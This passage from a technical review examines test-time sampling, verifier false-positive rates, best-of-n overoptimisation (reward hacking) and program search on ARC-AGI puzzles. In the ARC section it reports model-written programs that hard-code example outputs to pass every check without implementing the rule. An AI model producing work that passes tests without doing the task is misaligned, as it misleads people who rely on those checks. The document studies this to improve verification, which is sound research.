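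This matters when a wrong program does damage. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, and ignored the cost of computing. With the figures above and a penalty of 1, two attempts are best, because from the third attempt onwards the expected losses on hard problems exceed the gains on easy ones. In their experiments, with a penalty of 4, five attempts or fewer were best for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At higher penalties, it was best not to use the model at all. At low penalties, the best number was sometimes much higher, because the share of wrong programs rose slowly for some models, which the researchers couldn't explain.

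### Checking the same answer again

Iyengar's analysis, from October 2026, extends this work to other kinds of verifier, including language models used as judges. It reports that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models, with 1.5% accepted from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% from GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' work, but the two studies measure different things. Iyengar reports the chance that a wrong program passes, while Stroebl and colleagues plot the chance that a passing program is right, which is why their results appear to disagree.

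A model's accuracy and its false positive rate can rise together. Suppose that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that correct programs always pass. With the acceptance rates above, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, but each is more likely to pass, probably because its wrong programs are nearly right. A false positive rate measured with one model therefore may not hold for its successor.

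Taking a majority vote among several judges may not help, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such calls raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of the two rates, t/f, fell slightly from 1.84 to 1.79, so the extra checking did not help.

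On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, checking each answer with nine calls instead of one led to a quarter fewer wrong answers being accepted and 7% more right ones. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points with four samples per question and by 4.8 with 64. The odds formula implies that repeated checking raises the limit only if it increases t/f, the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, so rejecting fewer right answers is not enough by itself.

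Strict checking can also hurt when there are few samples. One software agent fixed 32.5% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, but 25.1% when a language model had to approve its single attempt. The model rejected good fixes, and there was no second attempt to replace them. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold was better than a lenient one.

Iyengar therefore recommends measuring the error rates on a small set of labelled problems before deciding how many samples to draw and how much checking to do. In each setting tested, some version of this method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Some of these tests used simulated verifiers. The method also assumes that samples for the same problem are independent, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers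 may bias it.

Once an answer has passed, more samples of the same problem can't improve the odds, so the user can stop sampling. On competitive programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same accuracy with 5 to 25% less computation.

### Why a ranker gets worse with more candidates

As more answers are sampled, accuracy on a single problem levels off with a pass-or-fail check but can fall with a ranker. Best-of-n always submits the answer with the highest score, which may be high because the answer is good or because the ranker has overrated it. More candidates make it more likely that one is badly overrated, and best-of-n will choose that one. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

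Best-of-n selection can get worse with more samples even when the ranker is almost perfect. Suppose that a model is right 30% of the time and that its ranker scores every right answer above every wrong one, except for one kind of wrong answer that appears once in 1,000 samples and gets the highest score of all. Best-of-n then succeeds only if the samples include a right answer and none of these top-scoring wrong ones. The probability of this is 0.999^n − 0.699^n, which is 96% for ten samples, 98% for twenty, 90% for a hundred, 37% for 1,000 and almost zero for 10,000.

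How far does best-of-n move away from the model's usual answers? The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each submitted answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely best-of-n is to submit it than the model is to write it in one attempt, and then average over the submitted answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this is at most

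log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms.

The formula is exact when no two answers share a score. Let u be the proportion of the model's answers that a given answer outscores. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n × u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which best-of-n changes that answer's probability. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over best-of-n answers, or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true value is lower when many samples are identical, and zero if the model always gives the same answer.

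The bound grows slowly, from 1.4 for ten samples to 3.6 for a hundred and 8.2 for ten thousand. This doesn't make a large n safe, because the bound is on an average, which can stay small even when a rare answer becomes much more likely. Best-of-n can make an individual answer up to n times more likely, and in the example above it raises the probability of the rare overrated answer. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives bounds for other measures. One of these measures averages over the model's own answers instead of the submitted ones, and its bound is n − 1 − log n, which is about 94 for a hundred samples and grows almost in proportion to n.

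### How many candidates a ranker can handle

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how these effects trade off. Let ε be the ranker's typical error on the model's own answers (the square root of its mean squared error). Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that best-of-n falls short of a good answer by at most about

C/n + √n × ε.

C is large when the model rarely produces good answers. If answers are either right or wrong, C is about 1/p. As n grows, the first term shrinks because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates, while the second term grows because the ranker's mistakes matter more. The second term's form follows from the factor of n above. If no answer becomes more than n times as likely, the mean squared error on the submitted answers is at most n × ε², and its square root is √n × ε.

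The best n under this bound is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). Halving the ranker's error therefore justifies only about 60% more samples. Huang and colleagues also proved that, for some combinations of model, ranker and problem, the loss does increase in the way the growing term describes. A particular ranker may do better than this worst case, but it is hard to know in advance how many candidates are too many, especially for an individual question.

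Their remedy, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, avoids automatically submitting the top-scoring answer. It works in three steps:

1. Draw n answers, score them and calculate a cutoff score.
2. Give each answer above the cutoff a weight proportional to how far above it the score lies. Answers below the cutoff get zero.
3. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Submit the first one accepted.

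An overrated answer then competes with every other answer that scored well. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is and limits how much more likely any answer can become, whatever n is. Extra samples therefore can't push performance below a guaranteed level, whereas in best-of-n the number of samples controls both the search for good answers and the exposure to errors.

Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 answers per question and tested best-of-n with n = 8,192. The table shows how accuracy on GSM8K changed with each of four reward models of increasing size, relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

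| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.61% | +0.87% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.10% | +5.61% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.12% | +12.03% |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.12% | +12.44% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing from thousands of answers was worse than drawing just one. The remedy prevented that loss, but it made no clear difference with the two largest reward models. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of method. Huang and colleagues say that many of their differences are not statistically significant. Their theory also predicts that best-of-n is near-optimal on right-or-wrong questions if n is well chosen. The comparison somewhat favours the remedy, because they used its best caution setting but didn't look for the best n.

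### How much could a better verifier recover?

All of these limits depend on how answers are selected, so a better verifier would raise them. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, accuracy can rise to coverage, as it does for Lean proofs. Even an imperfect ranker can help a lot. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak judges and reward models. On MATH-500, its top-scoring answer was right 86% of the time with four samples and 93% with 64, compared with about 81% for answers chosen using judges alone.

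Evidence also suggests that right answers can be recognised even when they are rare. Brown and colleagues read solutions to GSM8K problems, including five problems on which at most 10% of the samples were right. One of the five had an error in the answer key. On the other four, the reasoning was sound in 11 of the 12 solutions they read, so a careful reader would have had some basis for recognising the right answers.

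But the same ranker can fail elsewhere. On GPQA, Weaver's top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, while a single call to a judge gave 46 to 49%. With many samples, the accuracy of the chosen answer depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are right, and the ranker's average performance may be a poor guide to that.

The gap between coverage and accuracy also overstates what a verifier could recover. Some of a weak model's samples with correct answers on MATH are probably lucky guesses, as the experiments by Yona and colleagues suggest. A verifier that reads the reasoning should reject those, so it probably could not recover all 43 points between the vote and coverage for the small Llama model.

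The verifier also has to be stricter as the number of samples grows, because the problems that the thousandth sample newly solves are mostly ones where p, the chance that a single sample is right, is tiny. For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the verifier can accept at most about one in 360 wrong answers when p = 5%, and about one in 19,000 when p = 0.1%. Proof checkers meet that standard easily, and Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean so that more problems can benefit from them. The judges in Iyengar's MATH-500 data accepted about half of all wrong answers, which is far too many to meet it.

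## What happens when a model samples thousands of programs for a grid puzzle?

Unlike final-answer mathematics questions, ARC puzzles let a model write many programs and filter them with the example pairs. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) tried this with about 8,000 programs per task. With three guesses per task, the method solved 50 of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. In a test by ARC Prize, GPT-4o with a simple prompt solved 9% of the public evaluation set.

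### From one puzzle to 8,000 programs

GPT-4o couldn't identify the colours of cells in images of grids larger than 12 by 12, and it made many mistakes at 8 by 8, so Greenblatt also gave it each grid as text. For tasks where the input and output have the same size, he labelled every cell with chessboard-style coordinates (A7, B3), listed the cells of each colour and grouped touching cells into shapes. The best version of the prompt also listed the cells that changed colour between input and output. With worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, a prompt was about 30,000 tokens long.

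The method then had four steps:

1. GPT-4o reasoned about the rule and wrote a Python program for it, about 5,000 times per task.
2. Software ran every program on the example inputs. A program passed only if it reproduced every example output exactly.
3. If fewer than 32 programs passed, the software picked the 12 failed programs whose outputs were closest to the right grids. GPT-4o saw what each program had produced and what it should have produced, and tried to correct the code. It made about 3,000 such attempts per task, with the largest share going to the closest program.
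4. The passing programs ran on the test input, and the three most common output grids became the three guesses. If there were fewer than three different grids, a vote weighted by closeness to the examples supplied the rest.

The software also rejected any answer identical to the test input. No ARC task has such an answer, but a program that changes nothing can look nearly right when the rule alters only a few cells.

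### More samples or more repairs?

Greenblatt wrote four versions of the prompt and measured them on the same 100 tasks.

| Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1,024 from the first prompt | 25% |
| 1,024 from the second | 27% |
| 1,024 from the third | 28% |
| 1,024 from the fourth | 30% |
| 2,048 from the fourth | 34% |
| All four prompts, 5,120 in total | 37% |
| The same 5,120, plus about 3,000 repairs | 50% |

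With the fourth prompt, each doubling of the number of samples added about 3 percentage points to the final score after the filter and the vote, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. Extra samples therefore raised accuracy as well as coverage, because the example pairs could be used to filter the programs.

Sampling thousands of programs works only because the model's programs are already close to the right one. As Greenblatt points out, 6,000 random Python programs would not solve the puzzle.

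Repair added 13 points. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without repair would take about 100,000 samples with the best prompt, or 1.5 million with the first. These estimates are uncertain because 100,000 is about fifty times the largest number of samples measured for the best prompt. Even so, 3,000 repairs clearly achieved more than 3,000 extra samples would have. GPT-4o often made small coding mistakes, such as being off by one cell, and a repair can correct these without finding the rule again.

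A larger experiment supports this. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) tested five open models on 400 evaluation tasks, with 6,000 programs per task. For all five, 3,000 samples followed by 3,000 repairs did better than 6,000 samples. With the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5-Coder, the score rose from 12.9% to 25.3%. Repairs in this experiment could build on earlier repairs, whereas Greenblatt used a single round.

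### Did mixing prompts help?

The four prompts together solved 37% of tasks with 5,120 programs. By the 3-point rule, the best prompt alone would have reached about 37% with 4,096 programs and 38% with 5,120. Mixing prompts therefore did no better than drawing the same number of samples from the best one. Greenblatt concluded that any benefit from variety didn't outweigh the loss from using weaker prompts.

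This is weak evidence against diversity, because the mixture was both more varied and, on average, of lower quality. If doubling the number of samples adds 3 points, a prompt that scores 3 points lower needs twice as many samples to match a better one. By this measure, the mixture was equivalent to about 3,500 samples of the best prompt, for which the rule predicts about 36%. Variety may have added a point, but one point is a single task here, and the figures for the best prompt are extrapolated from smaller runs. An appendix to the post suggests that the mixture helped somewhat.

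The prompts also shared some worked examples and all went to the same model, so the programs may not have differed much. A better test would use prompts that perform equally well on their own and check whether they fail on different tasks.

### The dispute over the record

Readers quickly challenged the post's title, which called the result "SoTA" (state of the art). The previous best score of 34% came from the contest's private tasks, while Greenblatt had used public ones. Commenters pointed out that the earlier system scored 52% on the public tasks. Greenblatt agreed that this mattered, edited the post, and wrote that he would not have made the claim if he had known the public score.

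ARC Prize then tested the method on a new "semi-private" set of unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists scores of 43% on these tasks and 42% on the public ones. A contest-winning system from 2020 fell from 39% on the public tasks to 17% on the semi-private ones. GPT-4o had probably seen the public tasks during training, so the steady score is good evidence that the method didn't depend on remembered answers. Greenblatt had said the submission would use fewer samples, which may partly explain the drop from 50% to 42%.

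The method took first place on the new leaderboard, which allowed closed models and far more computation than the contest. It may not have been the best overall, because the developer of a leading contest entry, which wasn't on the leaderboard, reported a higher score on the public tasks. The method also didn't stay first for long. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks within the leaderboard's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

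### How a wrong program can pass every example

The example pairs come with the task, so checking programs against them requires no separate verifier. A wrong program is unlikely to pass by luck, since it has to get every cell right in about three grids. Those that pass usually either hard-code the example outputs or follow a rule that happens to match the true one on those pairs.

Pourcel and colleagues found programs of the first kind in their system, SOAR, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own attempts. The prompt includes the example outputs, so the model can copy them into its code. One program measured the input grid's height and width and returned a stored grid for each of four sizes, or the input unchanged for any other size. Such a program can pass every example without implementing any of the puzzle's rule.

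Hard-coded programs can also distort a vote. SOAR groups programs by the grid they produce for the test input and favours grids from programs that did well on the examples. A hard-coded program gets a perfect score on the examples, so it counts as much as a correct one. If many such programs return the test input unchanged, they form a large group that can win the vote. Greenblatt's rule against unchanged grids would remove that group. Pourcel and colleagues suggest a more general check that discards any program whose code contains a grid that it outputs. They don't report how common hard-coding was or how much the check improved the score.

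Selection remained imperfect in SOAR even with the examples to help. Averaged across the models, the vote's score was 9.5 percentage points below coverage.

A program can also follow a genuine rule that is still wrong. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, describe a task in which the solver must draw a border around nested coloured shapes. The correct thickness is the side of the innermost shape if that shape is a square, and one less than its shorter side if it is a rectangle. The model instead wrote programs that used the gap between the shapes or the difference between their colour numbers, whichever was larger, with a special case for single cells. Both rules fit all five examples.

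| Pair | Innermost shape | Thickness, right rule | Thickness, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 4 × 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Example 2 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Example 4 | 3 × 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Example 5 | 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 4 × 4 | 4 | 5 |

In one system, all five programs used the wrong rule and drew a border five cells thick. Running them on the examples again couldn't have revealed the mistake. A solver needs another reason to prefer the right rule, such as a sense that arithmetic on colour numbers is contrived.

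### Five programs instead of five thousand

By July 2026, when Moghe and Chin published their study, a system could reach a similar score with only a few programs per task. They used DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, with its built-in reasoning mode turned off and no special training on ARC. Their first system divides the work into two stages:

1. Five "explorers", which are separate runs of the model at temperature 0.5, study the example pairs and summarise the patterns they find.
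2. Five "definers" each read all five summaries and write a program, at temperature 0. If the program reproduces at least half of the example pairs but not all, the definer gets one chance to repair it.

Software ranks the programs by how many pairs they reproduce, merges those that give the same grid on the test input, and submits the top two grids. Unlike in a vote, the number of programs that produce a grid doesn't affect its rank, so a wrong grid produced by four programs uses only one guess.

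In the second system, a definer whose program fails can also request two new explorers, up to three times, and tell them which rules have already failed. On the border task, four of the five definers still settled on the wrong rule. The fifth requested new explorers and found the right one. After merging, only two different grids remained, so the system submitted both and solved the task. A vote with two guesses would also have solved it, but a second popular wrong answer could have pushed the right one out of the top two.

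Moghe and Chin tested both systems and two simple baselines on all 400 public evaluation tasks. In the baselines, the model wrote a single grid directly.

| Method | Guesses | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 1 | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| Written reasoning, then grid | 1 | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Explorers and definers | 2 | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| The same, with new explorers on request | 2 | 67.25% | $0.62 |

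With two guesses instead of three, Greenblatt's method solved 48% of its 100 tasks. Moghe and Chin put its cost at around $400 per task, which is the total bill of about $40,000 divided by 100. That bill also covered development, so the final run must have cost less. The two studies used different models, so the newer study's lower cost can't all be due to its method.

Most of the benefit came from exploring more rather than writing more programs. With one explorer, the first system solved at most 45.5% of tasks, even with five definers. Its best score rose to 52.75% with two explorers and 57.5% with five. With five explorers, the fourth and fifth definers each added less than a percentage point, probably because all the definers received the same summaries and ran at temperature 0.

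Repair added 0.75 points, too little to distinguish from no effect, whereas it added 13 points for Greenblatt. One reason may be that each definer had a single repair, while Greenblatt's programs shared about 3,000. Another may be that repair can't easily fix a program based on the wrong idea. Moghe and Chin saw definers correctly identify what was failing and then keep patching the same rule. The second system solved 45 tasks that the first did not, and on 31 of them the successful definer had requested new explorers. Moghe and Chin didn't test the second system without this option, so its extra rounds of revision may account for some of the gain.

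They conclude that the systems were limited by a lack of good candidates rather than by difficulty recognising them. In both systems, the two submitted grids included a correct answer on about 95% of the tasks for which at least one program was right. On most tasks, either nearly all the programs were right or none were. But choosing two grids from at most five is much easier than choosing from thousands, and SOAR's larger gap suggests that selection is still a problem there.

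A fair number of wrong programs also pass the examples. In the second system, about 66% of definer runs ended with a program that reproduced every example pair, but only about 56% of all candidates gave the right test grid, so at least one in seven passing programs must have been wrong.

The scores may be somewhat high, because Moghe and Chin chose their settings on the same 400 tasks, which are public and may have been in the model's training data. The comparison between the four methods is more reliable, and they ranked in the same order with a second model, Qwen3-235B, on 99 tasks.

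It is unclear how much of the rise from 30% to 57.5% came from writing programs. The explorers and definers also called the model many more times and had two guesses instead of one. Moghe and Chin didn't try giving the explorers' summaries to a model that writes the grid directly, partly because a grid written that way can't be ranked by its score on the example pairs.

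## Why is writing the whole grid directly a different problem?

Unlike a program, a directly written grid can't be tested on an ARC task's example pairs. A model that writes the grid also has to choose each cell's colour in turn, whereas a program applies one rule to every cell. The model's choices must fit together, and a grid with one wrong cell out of 400 gets no credit.

### One wrong cell loses the point

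If a model picks the right colour for each cell with probability p, independently of the other cells, it gets all 400 cells of a 20 × 20 grid right with probability p^400. That is 67% when p is 99.9%, but only 1.8% when p is 99%.

| Grid | Chance that it is all right at 99.9% per cell | At 99% per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 91% |
| 10 × 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 20 × 20 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 30 × 30 | 41% | 0.01% |

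A program is also a long string of tokens, and one wrong token can break it. But many different programs can express the same rule, whereas only one grid is right. A broken program usually fails the examples, so software discards it, while a grid with one wrong cell stays among the candidates.

Small changes in temperature therefore have a large effect on the chance of a perfect grid. If each cell has a single rival colour with probability 0.1%, the odds of the right colour are 999 to 1. A temperature of 1.5 raises those odds to the power 1/1.5, which reduces them to about 100 to 1, or a 99% chance of the right colour in each cell. The chance of a perfect grid then falls from 67% to 1.9%. If all nine other colours share the 0.1% equally, it falls to about 0.03%, because the higher temperature makes each of the nine more likely. With one rival and a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a perfect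 grid rises to 99.96%.

Greedy decoding avoids these slips if the model's most probable colour is right in every cell, but it always fails if that colour is wrong in even one. For example, suppose the right colour has a probability of 40% in one cell, where a wrong colour is more probable, and 99.9% in each of the other 399. Greedy decoding never produces the right grid, while random sampling at temperature 1 produces it 27% of the time.

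Drawing more samples raises only coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct. If each try has a 1.8% chance of producing the right grid, a hundred tries will include it 84% of the time, but no test can identify which one it is.

Real cells aren't independent, because the model bases each one on the cells it has already written. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual worry that after one error, every later token builds on corrupted text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this effect in tasks with many turns. The more errors the researchers put into earlier turns, the worse the models did later, and this happened in larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect.

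This matters little for a single grid, because the first wrong cell already loses the point, no matter how many more follow. The multiplication is still exact if 99.9% is the chance that a cell is right given that all the cells before it are right.

The calculation can fail badly if p is instead a model's average accuracy over all cells. Suppose a model misreads the rule on one grid in ten, gets 40 of the 400 cells wrong each time, and makes no other mistakes. Its average accuracy is 99% per cell, so the calculation gives 1.8% of grids correct, but the model actually gets 90% right.

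Cells also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that mistakes in long texts are concentrated in a few key tokens, while the context almost determines the rest. In a grid, the hard cells are probably those where a shape begins or ends, and a large empty background may add little risk of error.

Large grids do seem to cause models trouble, though. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style tasks, each built around one concept. On counting tasks, whose answers are often a single row or column, OpenAI's o3 got 80% right and people got 61%. On clean-up tasks, which require removing stray cells and copying the rest of the grid, o3 got 47% and people got 89%. The researchers take this as a sign that models struggle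 to produce complex grids. But the clean-up tasks were also among those where the models most often settled on a rule the designers hadn't intended, so copying errors can't explain the whole gap.

### Slips and misread rules

Whether a vote helps depends on why a grid is wrong. The model may have made a slip, following the right rule but getting a cell wrong, or it may have misread the rule, in which case it may still apply the misread rule perfectly.

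Different samples tend to have errors in different cells. If each cell is right 99% of the time and has one possible wrong colour, only 1.8% of samples are entirely correct, but the correct grid is still 99 times as common as any particular grid with one wrong cell. Voting on whole grids will therefore find it with enough samples. Voting on each cell separately needs far fewer. If errors are independent, taking the most common colour in each cell gives a perfect grid 89% of the time with three samples and 99.6% with five.

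When a model misreads a rule, many of its samples can repeat the same mistake. Suppose that 60% of samples follow the same wrong rule, 40% follow the right one, and each cell has a 0.1% chance of a slip. The wrong rule's grid, free of slips, then makes up 40% of the samples, and the correct grid makes up 27%. Drawing more samples makes the wrong grid more certain to win the vote. Voting cell by cell doesn't help either, and when samples follow several different rules, it can produce a mixture that follows none of them.

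Which kind of error is more common? Beger and colleagues asked each model to state its rule in words as well as give the grid, and then judged the rules by hand. In over 90% of the cases, the grid matched the stated rule, so the rules are a fair guide to what went wrong. When o3 worked from text without running code, its wrong grids came with

- the intended rule in 8% of cases;
- a rule that fitted the examples but missed the intended concept in 48%;
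- a rule that didn't fit the examples in 43%.

Slips were therefore a small part of o3's failures. With access to Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 9% of its wrong grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 6% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 30%. Some of Claude's slips were probably formatting errors, since its accuracy rose from 55% to 59% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format. Weaker models may slip more often, but the researchers didn't classify the rules given by GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering and got only 15% of the grids right.

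The 48% also limits how much checking against the examples could help. Even if o3 had turned those rules into programs, the programs would have passed every example pair, as the wrong border rule did in Moghe and Chin's study.

The evidence that misread rules repeat is only partial. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test inputs. Two runs of o3 on the same input received the same label (intended, unintended or incorrect) 68% of the time. If the label didn't depend on the task, two runs would agree about 47% of the time. A model's reading of a task is therefore fairly stable, but it varies. The 68% figure may overstate the stability, because two runs labeled "incorrect" can follow different wrong rules.

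### What does a higher temperature vary?

If a model's usual interpretation of a task is wrong, extra samples help only if some are based on a different interpretation. Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get variety, but there is reason to think it produces small mistakes more readily than new interpretations.

Temperature acts on each token separately, whereas a new reading changes many cells together according to one rule. The model can switch to the new reading at a single cell, the first where the two readings disagree, but it must then write all the other cells correctly. Suppose that at this cell the model gives 95% probability to the usual reading's colour and 5% to the new one's, and that it then follows whichever reading it picked with 99.9% accuracy in each of the other 399 cells.

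| Temperature | Starts the other reading | Makes no slip elsewhere | Clean grid for the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% | 3.4% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 1.9% | 0.23% |

The higher temperature more than doubles the chance of starting the other reading, but clean grids that follow that reading become about fourteen times rarer.

This argument needs testing, and its result depends on the assumed numbers. A higher temperature could still help if the grid is small or the model is almost certain of the easy cells. To test this directly, one could sample grids at several temperatures and count how many of the wrong ones follow a different but consistent rule and how many just contain isolated wrong cells.

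Most of the existing evidence is indirect because it comes from models that state a rule in words or code. *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (2024) tested seven temperatures from 0 to 2. The number of programs that behaved differently rose up to a temperature of about 1.33, but accuracy stopped improving at about 1.0. The quality of the rules fell before the text became garbled. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) reports that a Llama model usually gave the same hypothesis five times at temperature 1, and that it gave many more nonsensical hypotheses above 1.0625. For whole grids, Beger and colleagues mention that models without built-in reasoning did worse above temperature 0, but they give no figures.

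One way around the problem is to have the model work in separate steps, describing the rule at a higher temperature and then writing the answer at temperature 0. Moghe and Chin's explorers and definers divided the work this way, though their definers wrote programs instead of grids.

### The same base model on both routes

Comparisons between writing programs and writing grids often use different models, which makes it hard to tell how much the method itself contributes. Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by fine-tuning two copies of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to write programs and the other to write grids. Both copies trained on the same 100,000 artificial puzzles, which language models had created by mixing and altering 100 hand-written programs.

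At test time, the program copy wrote 2,048 programs per task, and software discarded those that failed the examples. The grid copy used beam search, which kept the 20 most probable partial answers as the model wrote. Unlike random sampling, beam search doesn't introduce errors by chance. A third system combined the two methods, submitting a program's answer if any program fitted the examples and a directly written grid otherwise.

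With two guesses per task, programs solved 18.78% of the 400 public evaluation tasks, direct output solved 15.25% and the combination solved 26.5%. The combined system used a direct grid only where no program fitted, so about half of the direct route's successes must have come on those tasks.

Two models can solve different tasks by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many copies from different random starting points. Copies tended to solve the same tasks if they used the same method, either writing a program or outputting the grid directly, but not if they used different methods. Programs did better at counting and combining several concepts, while direct output did better at judgements that are awkward to write in code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

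About 9% of the sampled programs that fitted the examples gave a wrong grid for the test input. Roughly half of these false positives came from tasks where most of the fitting programs were right, so a vote would have removed them.

Which of the two routes does better depends on the training data and the number of samples. The table also includes results from a longer version of the paper, in which Li and colleagues trained on up to 400,000 puzzles.

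| Set-up | Programs | Direct output | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles, cheaper data | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| 100,000 puzzles, better data | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
| Larger system, a few hundred programs, beam of 3 | 14% | 32.25% | 36.5% |
| Larger system, 20,000 programs, improved direct output | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% |

Direct output scored far higher than program generation when the model wrote only a few hundred programs per task. Writing about fifty times as many programs closed most of the gap, as expected when software can check each attempt. Direct output improved from 32.25% to 43% through test-time training, in which the model briefly trains on the task's own example pairs before it answers, and through ranking candidate grids by the probability the model assigns them in several altered views of the puzzle.

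### When direct output beats program search

A model that writes the grid directly can be trained on a new task's example pairs at test time, because each pair contains the kind of answer the model has to write. A model that writes programs can't be trained this way, because nobody has the right program for a new task.

In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, Barbadillo (2025) got much better results on the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks from direct output than from program search. Barbadillo adapted the direct-output system that had won the 2024 contest to train on each task separately, and it scored 11.94% on the contest leaderboard in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored under 5%. Barbadillo then spent most of the contest on program search, using the program-writing model that Li and colleagues had released. With 512 programs per task, this approach solved about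 22% of the evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, and it solved none of the contest's private test tasks.

A filter can't help if no candidate is right, which seems to be what happened here. But the comparison is uneven because the two systems used different models and training data, the 11.94% and the 0.8% come from different sets of tasks, and the contest's hardware allowed little more than 512 programs per task. The scores are also low by current standards. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists a public system that reached 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 by March 2026.

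Barbadillo also tried a form of test-time training for program search. A program that fails the task is still correct for the grids it does produce, so the model can train on that program paired with those grids. With the same 512 attempts, this raised the share of ARC-AGI-1 tasks solved from 23.3% to 28.3%. Test-time training had raised Barbadillo's direct-output score in the previous year's contest from 11% to 33%.

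Despite these results, Barbadillo expects programs to outperform writing the grid directly. Code can express several interacting rules, and running a program on the examples can reveal that it is wrong. A computer also runs a correct program without mistakes, while a model writing the grid itself may find the right rule and still apply it incorrectly.

A controlled experiment gives this view some support. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, trained several systems on 14 simple tasks, such as flipping a grid or shifting it one column to the right, and tested them on seven tasks that combined the same operations in new ways. With three minutes per puzzle, Ouellette's program search solved 80%, while direct output with test-time training and a vote over eight grids solved 10%. The same program-writing network also solved only 10% when it wrote the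 most probable program without searching, so most of the advantage came from searching and checking rather than from writing code.

The direct-output system did much better in its usual form, which uses a language model pretrained on a large body of text and adds altered copies of the training tasks. It solved 90% of the tasks this way, or 50% without test-time training. But the altered copies revealed some answers, since mirroring "shift right" produces "shift left", which was one of the test tasks. Ouellette concludes that test-time training mainly helps a model use what it has already learned. The experiment may favour writing programs, though, because every task was a short combination of operations that suit code.

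In the 2024 contest, neither route was clearly better. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best entries using either route alone scored around 40%, and that all the top scores came from combining the two. They also say that no direct-output system without test-time training scored above 11%. That figure looks too low, since Li and colleagues report that their smaller direct-output system scored 18% on the private tasks without test-time training.

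### Using a direct prediction to choose a program

Li and colleagues used direct output only when every program failed the examples. Direct output can also help when more than one program passes. In Moghe and Chin's border task, a direct prediction of the test output could have helped choose between the right rule and a wrong one that also fitted every example.

Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, built such a method, called SYNTRA:

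1. A model writes many programs, and software keeps those that fit the examples.
2. Software runs these programs on the test inputs and merges those that give the same outputs.
3. For a test input on which the programs disagree, a second model sees the candidate outputs and predicts the right one. Software finds the candidate closest to this prediction and removes every program that gave a different output.
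4. Step 3 repeats until only one set of outputs remains.

Matching the prediction to the nearest candidate should correct many small errors. If the second model gets a cell or two wrong, its prediction will usually still be closest to the same candidate, and the program supplies the exact grid. The second model still has to identify the right reading.

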